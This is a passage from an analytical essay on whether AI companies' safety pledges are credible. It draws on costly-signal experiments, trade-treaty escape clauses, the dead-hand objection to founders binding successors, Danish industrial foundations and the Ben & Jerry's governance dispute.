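If the sceptics are right about voters, and customers and employees behave similarly, publishing a safety pledge adds little to what a company would lose by abandoning its safety practices. People who want careful testing will be angry if a company stops testing, whether or not it had promised to continue, and people who don't care about testing won't mind the broken promise. Snyder and Borghard also cite a survey experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which a president who could point to new information escaped most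 of the punishment for backing down, and a company that drops a pledge can nearly always point to new information too.

Other experiments have tested whether costly signals persuade the people who receive them. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) surveyed members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, as well as the public. Both sunk-cost and hand-tying signals affected how determined respondents thought the sender was. This suggests that people other than game theorists reason as the theory predicts, though judging a signal in a survey is easier than acting on it in a crisis.

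Quek tested how much the size of the cost matters. In December 2017, he recruited 1,707 American adults online. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. In this scenario, the threat carried one of his four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

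| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost (2) | High cost (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For sunk, hand-tying and installment costs, a low-cost threat scored slightly lower on credibility than a free one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. High costs raised credibility for sunk-cost and hand-tying signals, but the difference between expensive and free threats was not statistically significant for installment costs. Reducible costs were the only kind for which each increase made a threat more credible. The results fit Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal gains the sender nothing, and they suggest that small corporate gestures deserve little extra trust.

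The rows are harder to compare with one another. Even the free threats scored anywhere from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on how Quek had worded the scenario, which suggests that respondents were reacting to more than the cost. The public also isn't given a score out of 10 for a company's commitment. In earlier experiments with real stakes, which Quek also describes, players he had given a stronger interest in fighting were more likely to sink costs, so the signal carried information. But the players on the other side gave way just as often whether or not they had seen it.

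### The value of good publicity

Critics can object that costly commitments mostly show how much a company wants to look good. The worked example unrealistically gave every company the same gain of 10. Suppose an insincere AI developer faces hostile legislators, so looking responsible is worth 20 to it. With an exit price of 30, it expects to pay 15, so it adopts the commitment. A sincere but little-known company might gain only 2 from the publicity. It expects to pay 3, so it doesn't adopt the commitment. Treating adoption as a mark of sincerity would be a mistake in both cases.

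One reply is that publicity is valuable only while people believe the signal. If the public notices that insincere companies keep adopting a commitment, it will stop rewarding them for it, and once the reward falls below 15 the insincere developer will no longer gain by adopting it. This reply assumes that the public is hard to fool. In Quek's sunk-cost experiment, 54 percent of the respondents who read about a threat that cost nothing found it credible, so companies may collect rewards for a long time for gestures that cost them little.

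A better reply is to compare the cost of a commitment with the publicity it was likely to bring. Suppose a voting rule is so obscure that the publicity from adopting it is worth only 2. An insincere company facing an exit price of 30 has no reason to adopt it. A sincere company that also values protecting its mission at 5 gains 7, against an expected cost of 3, so it adopts the rule. By this reasoning, an obscure clause that is legally difficult to remove is better evidence of sincerity than a promise made at a product launch.

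Refusing a strict commitment is weaker evidence of insincerity than adopting one is of sincerity. Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments have generally avoided tying their hands, during the Cold War and since, because they fear getting dragged into the wrong war. A sincere company may likewise refuse a commitment with a heavy penalty for backing out because it worries that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake. In the imaginary group of 100 companies, where only 10 percent of the insincere ones adopted the commitment, 5 of the 50 companies that held back were sincere. The real proportion could be much higher if this worry is common.

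Whether or not a company should get credit for sincerity, its founders' willingness to risk an exit penalty of 30 is evidence only about the founders. They may have had a 0.1 chance of wanting out when they adopted the commitment, but the directors who replace them could easily have a 0.5 chance. The penalty still affects what those directors do, provided nobody has lowered it.

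## The view that a planned way out is part of a good commitment

A sincere company may refuse a heavy exit penalty because it fears that the commitment will turn out to be a mistake. Scholars of international treaties have long studied this fear, and many recommend writing an exit into the commitment. On this view, a company deserves more credit for saying in advance when it may suspend a pledge, who will check its reasons and what consequences it will face than for simply calling the pledge permanent.

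On this view, a rule with no exit fails in one of two ways. Cautious parties may refuse to sign it, or agree only to something too modest to matter. The legal scholar Alan Sykes argued in 1991 that trade negotiators who cannot foresee political pressure offer fewer concessions if they can never withdraw them. Parties who do sign may break the rule in a crisis, and an openly broken rule is hard to revive.

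Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares treaty exits to insurance policies. He also warns that if leaving is easy, governments will leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will put less effort into complying. Withdrawal ends an obligation altogether, whereas an escape clause lets a party suspend it under stated conditions, usually with a penalty, and the party is expected to resume it later.

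### The trade safeguard

The best-known escape clause is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty in which governments promised each other lower trade barriers. It was modeled closely on a clause in a 1942 trade agreement between the United States and Mexico. *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide from the World Trade Organization, which now administers the treaty, sets out the text and its early history. A government may suspend a promise on a product if unforeseen developments, together with the promise itself, lead to a surge in imports that causes or threatens serious injury to domestic producers. It may do so only as far and as long as the injury requires, and it must notify and consult the other members. If they can't agree, it may still go ahead, and the exporting countries may then withdraw concessions of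 about the same value.

An early dispute showed how loosely these words can be read. The United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats, and Czechoslovakia complained. In 1951 a working party of members agreed that a change in hat fashions was not an unforeseen development, but that American negotiators could not have foreseen how much the change would affect competition. The United States therefore met the condition. The evidence of serious injury was inconclusive, and the working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt. An AI company could use the same reasoning to drop a pledge, by arguing that it had expected competition but not such fast competition.

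The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect with the organisation in 1995, made the conditions stricter. A government must now investigate first, hear from importers and exporters, and publish its findings on every relevant question of fact and law. A safeguard may last up to four years, or eight if the government shows that the safeguard is still needed and the industry is adjusting. If it is due to last more than a year, the government must relax it at regular intervals. Once it ends, the government must wait as long as it lasted, and at least two years, before imposing another on the same product, though the rules are looser for short measures.

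The agreement also reduced the consequences of a lawful exit. A government using the clause must try to offer compensation to exporting countries, which may retaliate if talks fail. But they must wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

### The steel tariffs of 2002–2003

*United States* (Grossman and Sykes, 2006) traces the best-known safeguard dispute to June 2001, when the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, asked the US International Trade Commission to investigate steel imports. President George W. Bush then imposed duties of up to 30 percent on a wide range of steel products from 20 March 2002. According to PBS's *Bush Lifts Steel Tariffs to Avert Trade War* (2003), he planned to keep them for three years so that American steelmakers could modernise. If the tariffs had met all the conditions, exporters could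 not have retaliated during those three years.

The European Communities asked for consultations on 7 March 2002, before the tariffs took effect, and seven other governments also brought complaints. The US Trade Representative's *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* records what followed. In July 2003 a WTO panel found that every measure broke the rules. The United States had to show unforeseen developments, increased imports, a causal link to the industry's injury, and a match between the imports it had investigated and those it had taxed, and for each measure it fell short on at least one of these. The United States appealed, and on 10 November the WTO's Appellate Body rejected some of the panel's reasoning about two of the ten measures but upheld its conclusion on all of them.

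The European Union then prepared retaliatory duties of about $2.2 billion. The German broadcaster DW reported that the targets included orange juice and farm equipment from states that would matter in the 2004 presidential election. Japan threatened a further $458 million, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Bush scraps steel tariffs* (2003). On 4 December Bush ended the tariffs, 16 months early. In a statement quoted by RFE/RL (2003), he gave a different reason, saying the tariffs had "achieved their purpose" and that economic circumstances had changed.

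People who favour escape clauses can point out that the world's largest economy returned to its obligations and the trade system survived. But the tariffs had lasted 20 months, justified by an emergency that the United States never proved, and it lost fairly little by its wrongful exit because the threatened duties never took effect. The tariffs ended because a tribunal had the power to reject the president's reasons and trading partners could hurt him politically.

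### What an exit should cost

The most influential theory of escape clauses comes from *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner. In their model, two governments promise each other low trade barriers. Both are better off if both keep the promise, but in any one period each would gain by raising its own barriers while the other keeps its low. That gain depends on how hard domestic firms are lobbying for protection, which neither government can predict. If the only punishment for cheating is that the other side stops cooperating for good, a strong enough burst of lobbying will end the agreement.

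Rosendorff and Milner then let each government raise its barriers for one period, visibly pay a penalty, and go back to cooperating in the next. The other government tolerates this because it may need to do the same one day. A government that wants its partner's future cooperation has its own reason to pay, so no court has to collect the penalty. An international body only needs to confirm that the government has paid.

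The government gains B this period by dropping the promise, loses k if it uses the escape clause to do so, and values the agreement's survival at K. It therefore gets 0 if it keeps the promise, B − k if it uses the clause, and B − K if it breaks the agreement for good. Suppose B is 5 in an ordinary year and 20 in an emergency, and K is 15.

| Price of the exit (k) | Ordinary year (B = 5) | Emergency (B = 20) |
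|---|---|---|
| 3 | Uses the clause and gains 2 | Uses the clause and gains 17 |
| 10 | Keeps the promise, since leaving would lose it 5 | Uses the clause and gains 10 |
| 100 | Keeps the promise | Breaks the agreement and gains 5 |

At a price of 3, the government never keeps its promise. At 100, it keeps the promise until the first emergency and then abandons it for good. At any price between 5 and 15, it keeps the promise in ordinary years, suspends it in emergencies and resumes it afterwards. If one year in ten is an emergency, the government keeps its promise in about 18 of 20 years on average at a price of 10. At a price of 100 it keeps it in only about 8, because there is a 65 percent chance that an emergency will end the agreement within the first ten years.

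These results depend on K, the value to the government of keeping the agreement alive. If K were 25, the government would need no escape clause. It would keep its promise even in an emergency with an exit price of 100, because breaking the agreement would gain it 20 and lose it 25. If K were only 4, no exit price would hold the government to its promise. At a price of 4 or more it would break the agreement even in an ordinary year, and at a lower price it would use the exit every year. Many AI companies may be in this second position, since the evidence on audience costs suggests that a company often loses little by dropping a published pledge.

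Rosendorff and Milner expect identical governments bargaining in advance to agree on a moderate penalty for using an escape clause, because neither knows which will need it. A government that special interests can easily capture, they add, would prefer a lower penalty. By the same reasoning, founders who expect investors to press hard for release, and still set a heavy penalty for it, give better evidence of sincerity than founders who can amend their pledge without penalty.

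### How governments use the exits they have

The history of trade law partly supports the model. Governments invoked Article XIX, the official exit, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They imposed antidumping duties, which penalise foreign firms for selling below fair value and require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Governments also got round Article XIX by persuading exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily". The WTO agreement banned these deals and made the official exit less burdensome by delaying retaliation. Yet *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?* (Bown, 2002) found that governments were still reluctant to use it, so that burden cannot have been the only obstacle.

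A company whose formal exit is difficult can likewise look for an informal one. Instead of amending its testing policy, it can decide that a new product is only an update, which the policy does not cover. Helfer lists self-serving readings of vague terms among the informal ways governments loosen treaties.

Krzysztof Pelc's *Making and bending international rules* examines how the designers of very different treaties arrived at similar safeguards against the abuse of escape clauses. His earlier research, which Helfer summarises, poses a problem for Rosendorff and Milner's argument. As governments used Article XIX more, compensation and retaliation dwindled until they played only a "trivial role". Governments instead had to show that their circumstances met the stated conditions, and others could challenge their account. Pelc regards compensation or retaliation and proof of an exception as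 alternative ways to prevent abuse. In the steel dispute the two worked together, since the ruling against the United States cleared the way for retaliation.

Across treaties more widely, exit clauses are common and governments seldom use them. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined a random sample of 142 treaties and found that 60 percent had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but more than half the security treaties did not. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, all from just 191 of the treaties (3.5 percent). Allowing for growth in treaty membership, the withdrawal rate held steady or fell slightly over the last fifty years of that period. Permission to leave evidently doesn't lead to mass withdrawal, though these figures don't count governments that stayed in a treaty and quietly ignored it.

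Governments also leave treaties and international organizations for different reasons. Some quit in protest at a ruling, as three Caribbean countries did in the late 1990s after human rights bodies had in effect abolished their death penalty. Others leave to press for changes, as the United States did with the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, both of which it later rejoined. Some withdrawals are administrative, because joining a revised treaty can require leaving the old one. Critics of AI companies should allow for similar cases, since a company that replaces a weak testing policy with a stronger one has also abandoned a commitment.

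### A way out for a company

Treaty exit clauses suggest what a company's exit clause should contain. The imaginary company that owes a tenth of its revenue to safety research could write such a clause into its charter. If its revenue is $1 billion a year, it owes $100 million annually. The clause would let it suspend the payment for one year if it would otherwise run out of cash. It must first give 60 days' notice, publish its accounts, and get an independent auditor's agreement, and it must later pay $150 million into an outside research fund. It may not use the clause again for two years. A healthy company would have little reason to claim an emergency, since it would gain $100 million now and lose $150 million later. A company about to miss its payroll would accept those terms.

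Such a clause also helps with a problem that Rosati identified in promises to oneself, which is that being released from the promise is hard to tell apart from breaking it. The founders set the conditions for release before anyone is tempted to break the commitment, and outsiders can later check whether the company met them.

Notice gives employees, customers and officials a chance to object while the company can still change its mind. Treaties that require notice most often set the period at six or twelve months, which an AI company would probably consider impossibly long. In urgent cases, trade law allows a government to act first on preliminary evidence, but the measure lapses after 200 days unless a full investigation justifies it.

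Most treaty exit clauses let a government leave without giving a reason, but trade safeguard rules require governments to publish their reasons, and some countries let a government overrule its central bank only if it does so openly. A company will seldom have a single, pure reason for dropping a commitment. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions (2022)* describes how industries that want protection ally with groups campaigning for public health or the environment, so that one policy serves both. A company that drops a test because it delays sales may also sincerely believe that faster release helps the public. Outsiders will therefore learn more by checking the facts the company relies on than by guessing its motive.

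A waiting period can apply before anyone may use the exit, or between one use and the next. Koremenos and Nau found that treaties were more likely to have longer waits before withdrawal when they addressed a "commitment problem", roughly the worry that a government will be tempted to go back on its own policy. Founders who distrust their successors have the same worry. A wait between uses discourages directors from exploiting what only they know. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, assume that each government knows how much pressure it is under and the others do not. A company's directors have a similar advantage over the public. If they use the clause in an ordinary year, they cannot use it in an emergency during the wait, so they have a reason to be honest about needing it even when nobody can check.

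Koremenos has also studied agreements that expire on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. A company could likewise adopt a pledge for three years at a time, but it could then drop the pledge by letting it expire, without having to announce or defend a decision.

Requiring an outsider's consent goes further than trade law does, because Article XIX lets a government proceed over its partners' objections. Under arms control treaties, a departing government often has to explain itself but can judge for itself whether its reasons are good enough. Consent is a weak check if it comes from stockholders who would profit from the exit, as it does when a large enough stockholder vote can override Anthropic's trust.

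### Who pays when a company leaves

The comparison with trade is weakest when it comes to who gets hurt. The Senate Finance Committee's *The GATT Provisions on Compensation and Retaliation* (1973) traces both remedies to the balance of benefits that members exchange. A country that raises its steel tariffs harms exporters in other member countries, whose governments can demand compensation or retaliate with their own tariffs. People endangered by an AI company that skips its safety tests have given the company nothing they can take back, and they have no vote on its decision. Governments also tolerated other countries' use of the escape clause because they might need it themselves, but the people endangered by an AI company never will.

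Suppose that skipping a test gains the company 20 in an emergency, the exit costs it 10, and the resulting risk does 50 of harm to the public. The company uses the clause, pays its 10 and returns to its policy the next year. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms the exit has worked perfectly, yet society as a whole is worse off by 30. Raising the price to 50 would not help if K is still 15, because the company would abandon the policy instead. The company would not voluntarily pay any price high enough to cover the harm. Some lawyers defend breaking a contract when the party who breaks it can compensate the other and still come out ahead, but that defence fails when the compensation never reaches the people harmed, and money may be of no use to them if the harm is catastrophic.

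Helfer notes the worry that escape clauses let governments break the rules just when compliance is needed most. An AI company will be most tempted to suspend its tests when a rival is about to release a more powerful system, which is also when its own system is likely to be powerful.

Arms control may therefore be a closer comparison than trade. Rosendorff and Milner point out that the main American–Soviet arms treaties had no clause allowing temporary suspension, although some let a party withdraw after giving notice. They attribute this to lower domestic uncertainty, since voters and lobbies take less interest in missiles than in imports. Another possible explanation is that even a brief suspension could be disastrous. If so, a sensible exit would let a company delay a product, publish its test results late or cut its research budget for a year, but never release an untested system.

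Human rights treaties offer a closer parallel to the endangered public, because the people harmed when a government suspends their rights are not parties to the treaty. Several of these treaties have a clause that lets governments suspend rights during a national emergency, subject to notice and international review. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Christopher Fariss studied suspensions from 1976 to 2007. They found that the governments most likely to use the clause were stable democracies where courts could restrain the executive and voters could remove it. These governments usually said which rights they were suspending and for how long. When governments without these checks used the clause, they generally withheld this information and kept their suspensions going for years. Eric Neumayer found that autocracies violated more rights during declared emergencies, but found no such increase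 among democracies.

All these governments could use the formal terms, but the ones that did so openly already had to answer to courts and voters at home. A company that writes a careful escape clause into its commitment still answers mainly to its investors, unless a regulator or an independent trustee can refuse its request to use the clause.

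## The objection that founders should not bind those who come after them

An independent trustee who can refuse a company's request to suspend a commitment makes the commitment harder to abuse. But because the founders created the trustee's post and wrote its instructions, the arrangement also gives them continuing influence over directors and owners who had no part in either. For more than two centuries, critics of constitutions and charities have objected that people of one time have no right to bind those who come after them. If this "dead-hand objection" is right, founders may deserve blame for making a mission hard to change.

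### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789, while the French were debating a new constitution, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, took up a question the debate had raised. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, he asked whether one generation has a right to bind another, and answered that it does not. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces but do not own it outright. If a man could load his land with debts that his successors had to pay, he could consume several lifetimes of its produce in his own, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

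Jefferson calculated how long one generation could bind the next. From a French table of deaths, he worked out that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Because the majority that passed a law would be gone by then, he concluded that a nation cannot validly contract a debt for longer than 19 years, and that every law and constitution expires at the same age. In an 1824 letter to John Cartwright, he still held that a new majority may change its predecessors' institutions to suit itself.

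He also answered the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He argued that repeal takes an effort that expiry does not, because the people cannot all assemble, factions capture their representatives, and every proposal runs into obstacles. For revocable commitments, this means that the legal power to amend a rule does not show that the people living under it accept it.

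Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one but did not fit human affairs. A constitution that lapsed at intervals would lose the respect that comes with age and would stir up factions at each renewal. If property laws expired on a known date, holdings would lose value as the date approached, and people would fight over what should replace them. He also disputed the theory, arguing that the living inherit land that the dead improved, and that a debt incurred to repel an invasion benefits people who are not yet born. The dead may therefore attach obligations to what they leave, provided the burden does not exceed the benefit. He added that people who do not object to an established law can be taken to have tacitly consented to it.

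Tacit agreement is a weak argument for binding someone born in a country, who may have no practical way to leave, but a much stronger one for binding a stockholder who chose to buy shares under a public charter. Jefferson's arithmetic also gives odd results for companies. If a third of a company's stockholders sold out each year, fewer than half of the original ones would remain after two years, and by his reasoning the charter would have expired.

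Madison's comparison of burden and benefit applies better to companies. If early employees accepted lower pay because they believed in a company's mission, later owners inherit the value of their work and can't fairly object to every condition that came with it. But Madison also hoped Congress would keep Jefferson's principle in view as a curb on "unjust or unnecessary burdens", and a founder's clause can be such a burden.

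### Gifts that outlive their purpose

Jefferson's list of arrangements that the living may change included lands given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges. Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later Louis XVI's finance minister, had attacked such gifts in his 1757 *Encyclopédie* article on foundations. He argued that founders cannot foresee what society will need, and that the people who run a foundation lose the founder's zeal while spending his money. If every person who ever lived had kept a tomb, he wrote, the living would have to dig up the dead to find land for their crops.

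John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in an 1833 essay on church and corporation property. The state would respect a founder's instructions during his life and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee, and could then put the money to better use. In 1869 he also defended endowments against critics who wanted to get rid of them, arguing that they can pay for ideas and experiments that most people don't yet support. Both his defence and his time limit apply to a company with an unpopular mission.

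Courts reach a similar compromise case by case in charity law, through a doctrine called cy-près (Norman French for "as near as possible"). When a charitable purpose becomes impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect the money to a similar purpose. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. In 1867, after the United States had abolished slavery, a Massachusetts court redirected the bequest to educating freed people.

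Courts generally refuse to change the terms of a charitable gift merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck left a fortune to benefit Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco, and it grew from about $10 million to several hundred million. The foundation managing it asked to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a California court refused. A company's stockholders usually have much more freedom, since they can amend a purpose that still works well.

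### Whose judgement should win

In *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a different objection, which would hold even if the founders were still alive. The political philosopher János Kis reconstructs it in order to answer it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). According to Kis, Waldron accepts that Ulysses may have himself tied up, because he is sane when he gives the order and will be out of his mind when he hears the Sirens. A political community is seldom in that position. The people who wrote its constitution held one view in good faith, and a later majority holds another. Nothing makes the earlier view the community's real one, so enforcing it settles a disagreement in favour of those who spoke first.

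Waldron grants that a community can panic, but thinks a delay would deal with that without taking the decision away from the majority. He adds that Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to decide for themselves what an abstract principle means, so a community bound by their interpretation is no longer following its own orders.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes had given the best-known answer to objections of this sort ten years earlier, in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today, and answered that binding rules also enable later generations to act. As Kis explains it, a group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide, and if every vote reopened the question of how to vote, the group would never get to the issue itself.

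Companies depend on rules set in the past. Ten thousand stockholders who have never met can replace a board because somebody long ago fixed the number of votes per share and the rules for meetings. But Waldron replies that settling a procedure, such as a quorum, which helps later owners to act, is different from ruling out particular decisions. A mission clause rules out decisions when it forbids later owners to sell a profitable product.

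Kis thinks the distinction is less sharp than Waldron supposes, because people choose procedures partly for the decisions they are likely to produce. One procedure can be more reliable than another even when everyone involved is rational. He also points out that Waldron's objections apply equally to elected parliaments, which Waldron supports, because their members are few, may disagree with most voters, and use their own judgement.

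Founders who let disinterested trustees elect directors need only claim that people with no money at stake will judge certain questions better, such as whether a product is safe enough to sell. The claim may be wrong, but it does not depend on the founders having come first or being wiser than later investors.

### Founders' shares and Danish foundations

Founders who keep control for themselves are harder to defend. Many technology companies give founders supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, owning 10 percent of the company gives him about 53 percent of the votes. A decision that costs the company $100 million costs him only $10 million, and the other owners, who bear the rest, cannot remove him.

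In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accepted that a founder's vision may justify dual-class stock at first, but argued that this justification weakens as the founder ages, the business changes, and control perhaps passes to heirs who lack the founder's talent. Founders can also sell much of their stock while keeping control, which they will rarely give up voluntarily. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore recommended a sunset, under which the extra votes end after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless stockholders unconnected with the founder vote to extend them. This is close to Jefferson's proposal, since those who want to keep the rule must gather the votes. Critics, including Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, have answered that a fixed date is arbitrary and that a founder may act in his own interest as it approaches.

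Denmark's industrial foundations are evidence that control can last for generations without ruining a company. They are self-governing bodies, typically set up by a founder who gives them a controlling stake that neither he nor his family can take back. The Carlsberg Foundation, which dates from 1876, controls the brewer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drugmaker. The economist Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that listed companies under foundation control performed no worse than others on the Copenhagen exchange. In later work with Christa Børsting, Johan Kuhn and Thomas Poulsen, Thomsen found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer.

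Some of this may be a selection effect, since founders are more likely to put a business into a foundation when it is already thriving. The record still rules out the strongest form of Turgot's argument, that an institution must decay after its founder dies. A public authority also supervises Danish foundations, and they need official approval to change their charters.

Foundation-controlled companies are a weaker guide to companies whose mission costs their investors money. A foundation that spends its dividends on scientific research wants the company to make large profits, and so do the other stockholders. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the researcher Idan Reiter put Novo Nordisk and Hershey in this group. They know of only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians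 of a mission sharply opposed to the investors' interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and it became known for supporting progressive causes. By 1999 the company's stock had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods conglomerate Unilever bought it. Under the agreement, which Fried and Reiter reconstruct from the contracts, Unilever appointed the chief executive and ran the company's finances and operations. A separate independent board took "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed.

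For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, its objection in 2008 saved a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, that the chief executive had proposed to close.

A dispute about Israel broke the arrangement. Avi Zinger had held a licence since the late 1980s to make and sell the ice cream there and in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Anuradha Mittal became chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the directors told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger kept selling there because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors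 told NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Senators called for an investigation, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by giving him everything he needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew trademarks but not the English ones.

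The independent directors sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would choose with its consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. It then rejected the groups she picked. An arbitrator found the first refusal reasonable, and in November 2024 the directors sued again.

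By then Unilever had announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and in December 2025 they became the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum gave Ben & Jerry's independent directors a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which made Mittal and two colleagues ineligible. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. In early 2026 the former directors went to court over the changes. Bebchuk and Kastiel might have approved of a term limit written into the original deal, but Magnum imposed this one on directors who were already in office and in dispute with the company.

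### Guardians who defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter call the outcome "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They tried to end sales of Ben & Jerry's ice cream in the territories, and Zinger now owns a business that can sell it there indefinitely. The usual worry about mission guardians is that they will give in to investors and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot dismiss them and nobody can write an incentive scheme for an aim as open-ended as benefiting society. Their other example is the OpenAI board that dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Within days he was back and most of the directors were leaving.

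The size of the harm to Unilever is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that its market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period, but the company had also published disappointing results at the time. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino 2026), a *Fortune* article, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, a longer period in which other causes could have contributed. The article also lists the resignation of Unilever's chief executive among the consequences, though Reuters linked his exit to a failed deal with the drugmaker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a related arbitration.

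The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that the guardians failed because they had too little power. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the board's agreement, and OpenAI's directors could not stop nearly all the staff from threatening to leave. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misjudged the limits of their authority. Two cases also cannot show that guardians usually backfire, especially since one of the arrangements worked tolerably for two decades and a board that deters a bad decision leaves little public evidence of it. But this reply doesn't help someone designing a company, because guardians strong enough to win such fights could cost investors far more, and investors who expected that would probably refuse to buy.

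The case is also an awkward example of the dead hand, since the founders' instructions did not settle the dispute. The 2000 agreement listed eleven priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone for cattle, and the company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan". In Fried and Reiter's view, this puts the Israel decision outside the mission. But the articles also speak of eliminating injustices in "international communities", which gave the directors some basis for the decision. The directors were living people applying their own judgement to an abstract text, as Waldron said judges do. Fried told Gioino that anyone designing such a structure has to imagine successors "who are not as congenial" as the people now in charge.

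### The objection applied to AI companies

Suppose an AI company's founders write two permanent rules into its charter. One gives their shares ten votes each, and the other bars the company from releasing a system until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Twenty years later, new owners hold nearly all the stock and want to repeal both rules.

The complaint about the voting rule is strong because the rule lets the founders decide every future question, including those nobody could have foreseen, and Mill's prudent person cannot see far ahead in AI. The founders also gave up nothing by adopting it, so it is weak evidence of their sincerity. The same doubt applies to the share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes, however good their intentions.

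The testing rule is easier to defend because it restrains the owners, who chose to buy shares, from endangering people who never bought any. If the rule lowered the value of each share from $100 to $90, the owners paid about $90, so abolishing it would give them a $10 gain per share while removing a protection from everyone else. Jefferson's principle also supports the rule. He objected to people using up what their successors will need, and a company that releases a disastrous system burdens later generations far more than a charter burdens later stockholders.

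The defence is weaker for savers whose pension funds buy whatever is in a stock index, since they hardly chose the charter, and the discount is fair only if buyers understood the rule. The test may also become useless as the technology changes, and the rule would then cost the owners money and protect nobody. The founders could allow for this by fixing the aim and letting someone else revise the test. A sunset vote of the kind Bebchuk and Kastiel propose would be a poor way to do it, because the stockholders voting would gain from dropping the rule. An outside body would be better placed to revise the test, but a broad mandate would give it the freedom that the Ben & Jerry's board had. Stockholders could keep the power to dismiss the body's members, which Fried thinks makes Anthropic's trust workable, but the body would then protect the public only as far as the stockholders allowed.

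Fried and Reiter also argue that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, their rivals will take up whatever profitable work the guarded companies refuse. The testing rule then makes the guarded companies' owners poorer without making the public safer, which removes the main argument for binding them. That argument would be stronger if rivals could not quickly build an equally dangerous system, or if a regulator required the same test of every company.

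## The view that credit depends on later conduct

A founder's successors usually decide whether to keep a commitment, whether or not the founder had a right to bind them. Some people therefore judge a commitment by what the company later does under it and give little weight to the founders' intentions.

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, adopt the same rule in the same month: neither will release a system until an outside laboratory has examined it for 90 days. Both companies' founders sincerely want to protect the public and expect to keep the rule, though either board can repeal it by a simple majority. Over the next five years, Alder meets little competition, and the wait never costs it a sale. Birch is about to release its main product when a rival announces a similar one, and its largest investor threatens to withhold money unless the product goes out at once. By then, new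 directors have replaced Birch's founders. They repeal the rule and release the product the next day, with the laboratory's examination half done.

The two companies deserved the same credit when they adopted the rule, and they still do, because Birch's founders were as sincere as Alder's and nothing the founders' successors did can change that.

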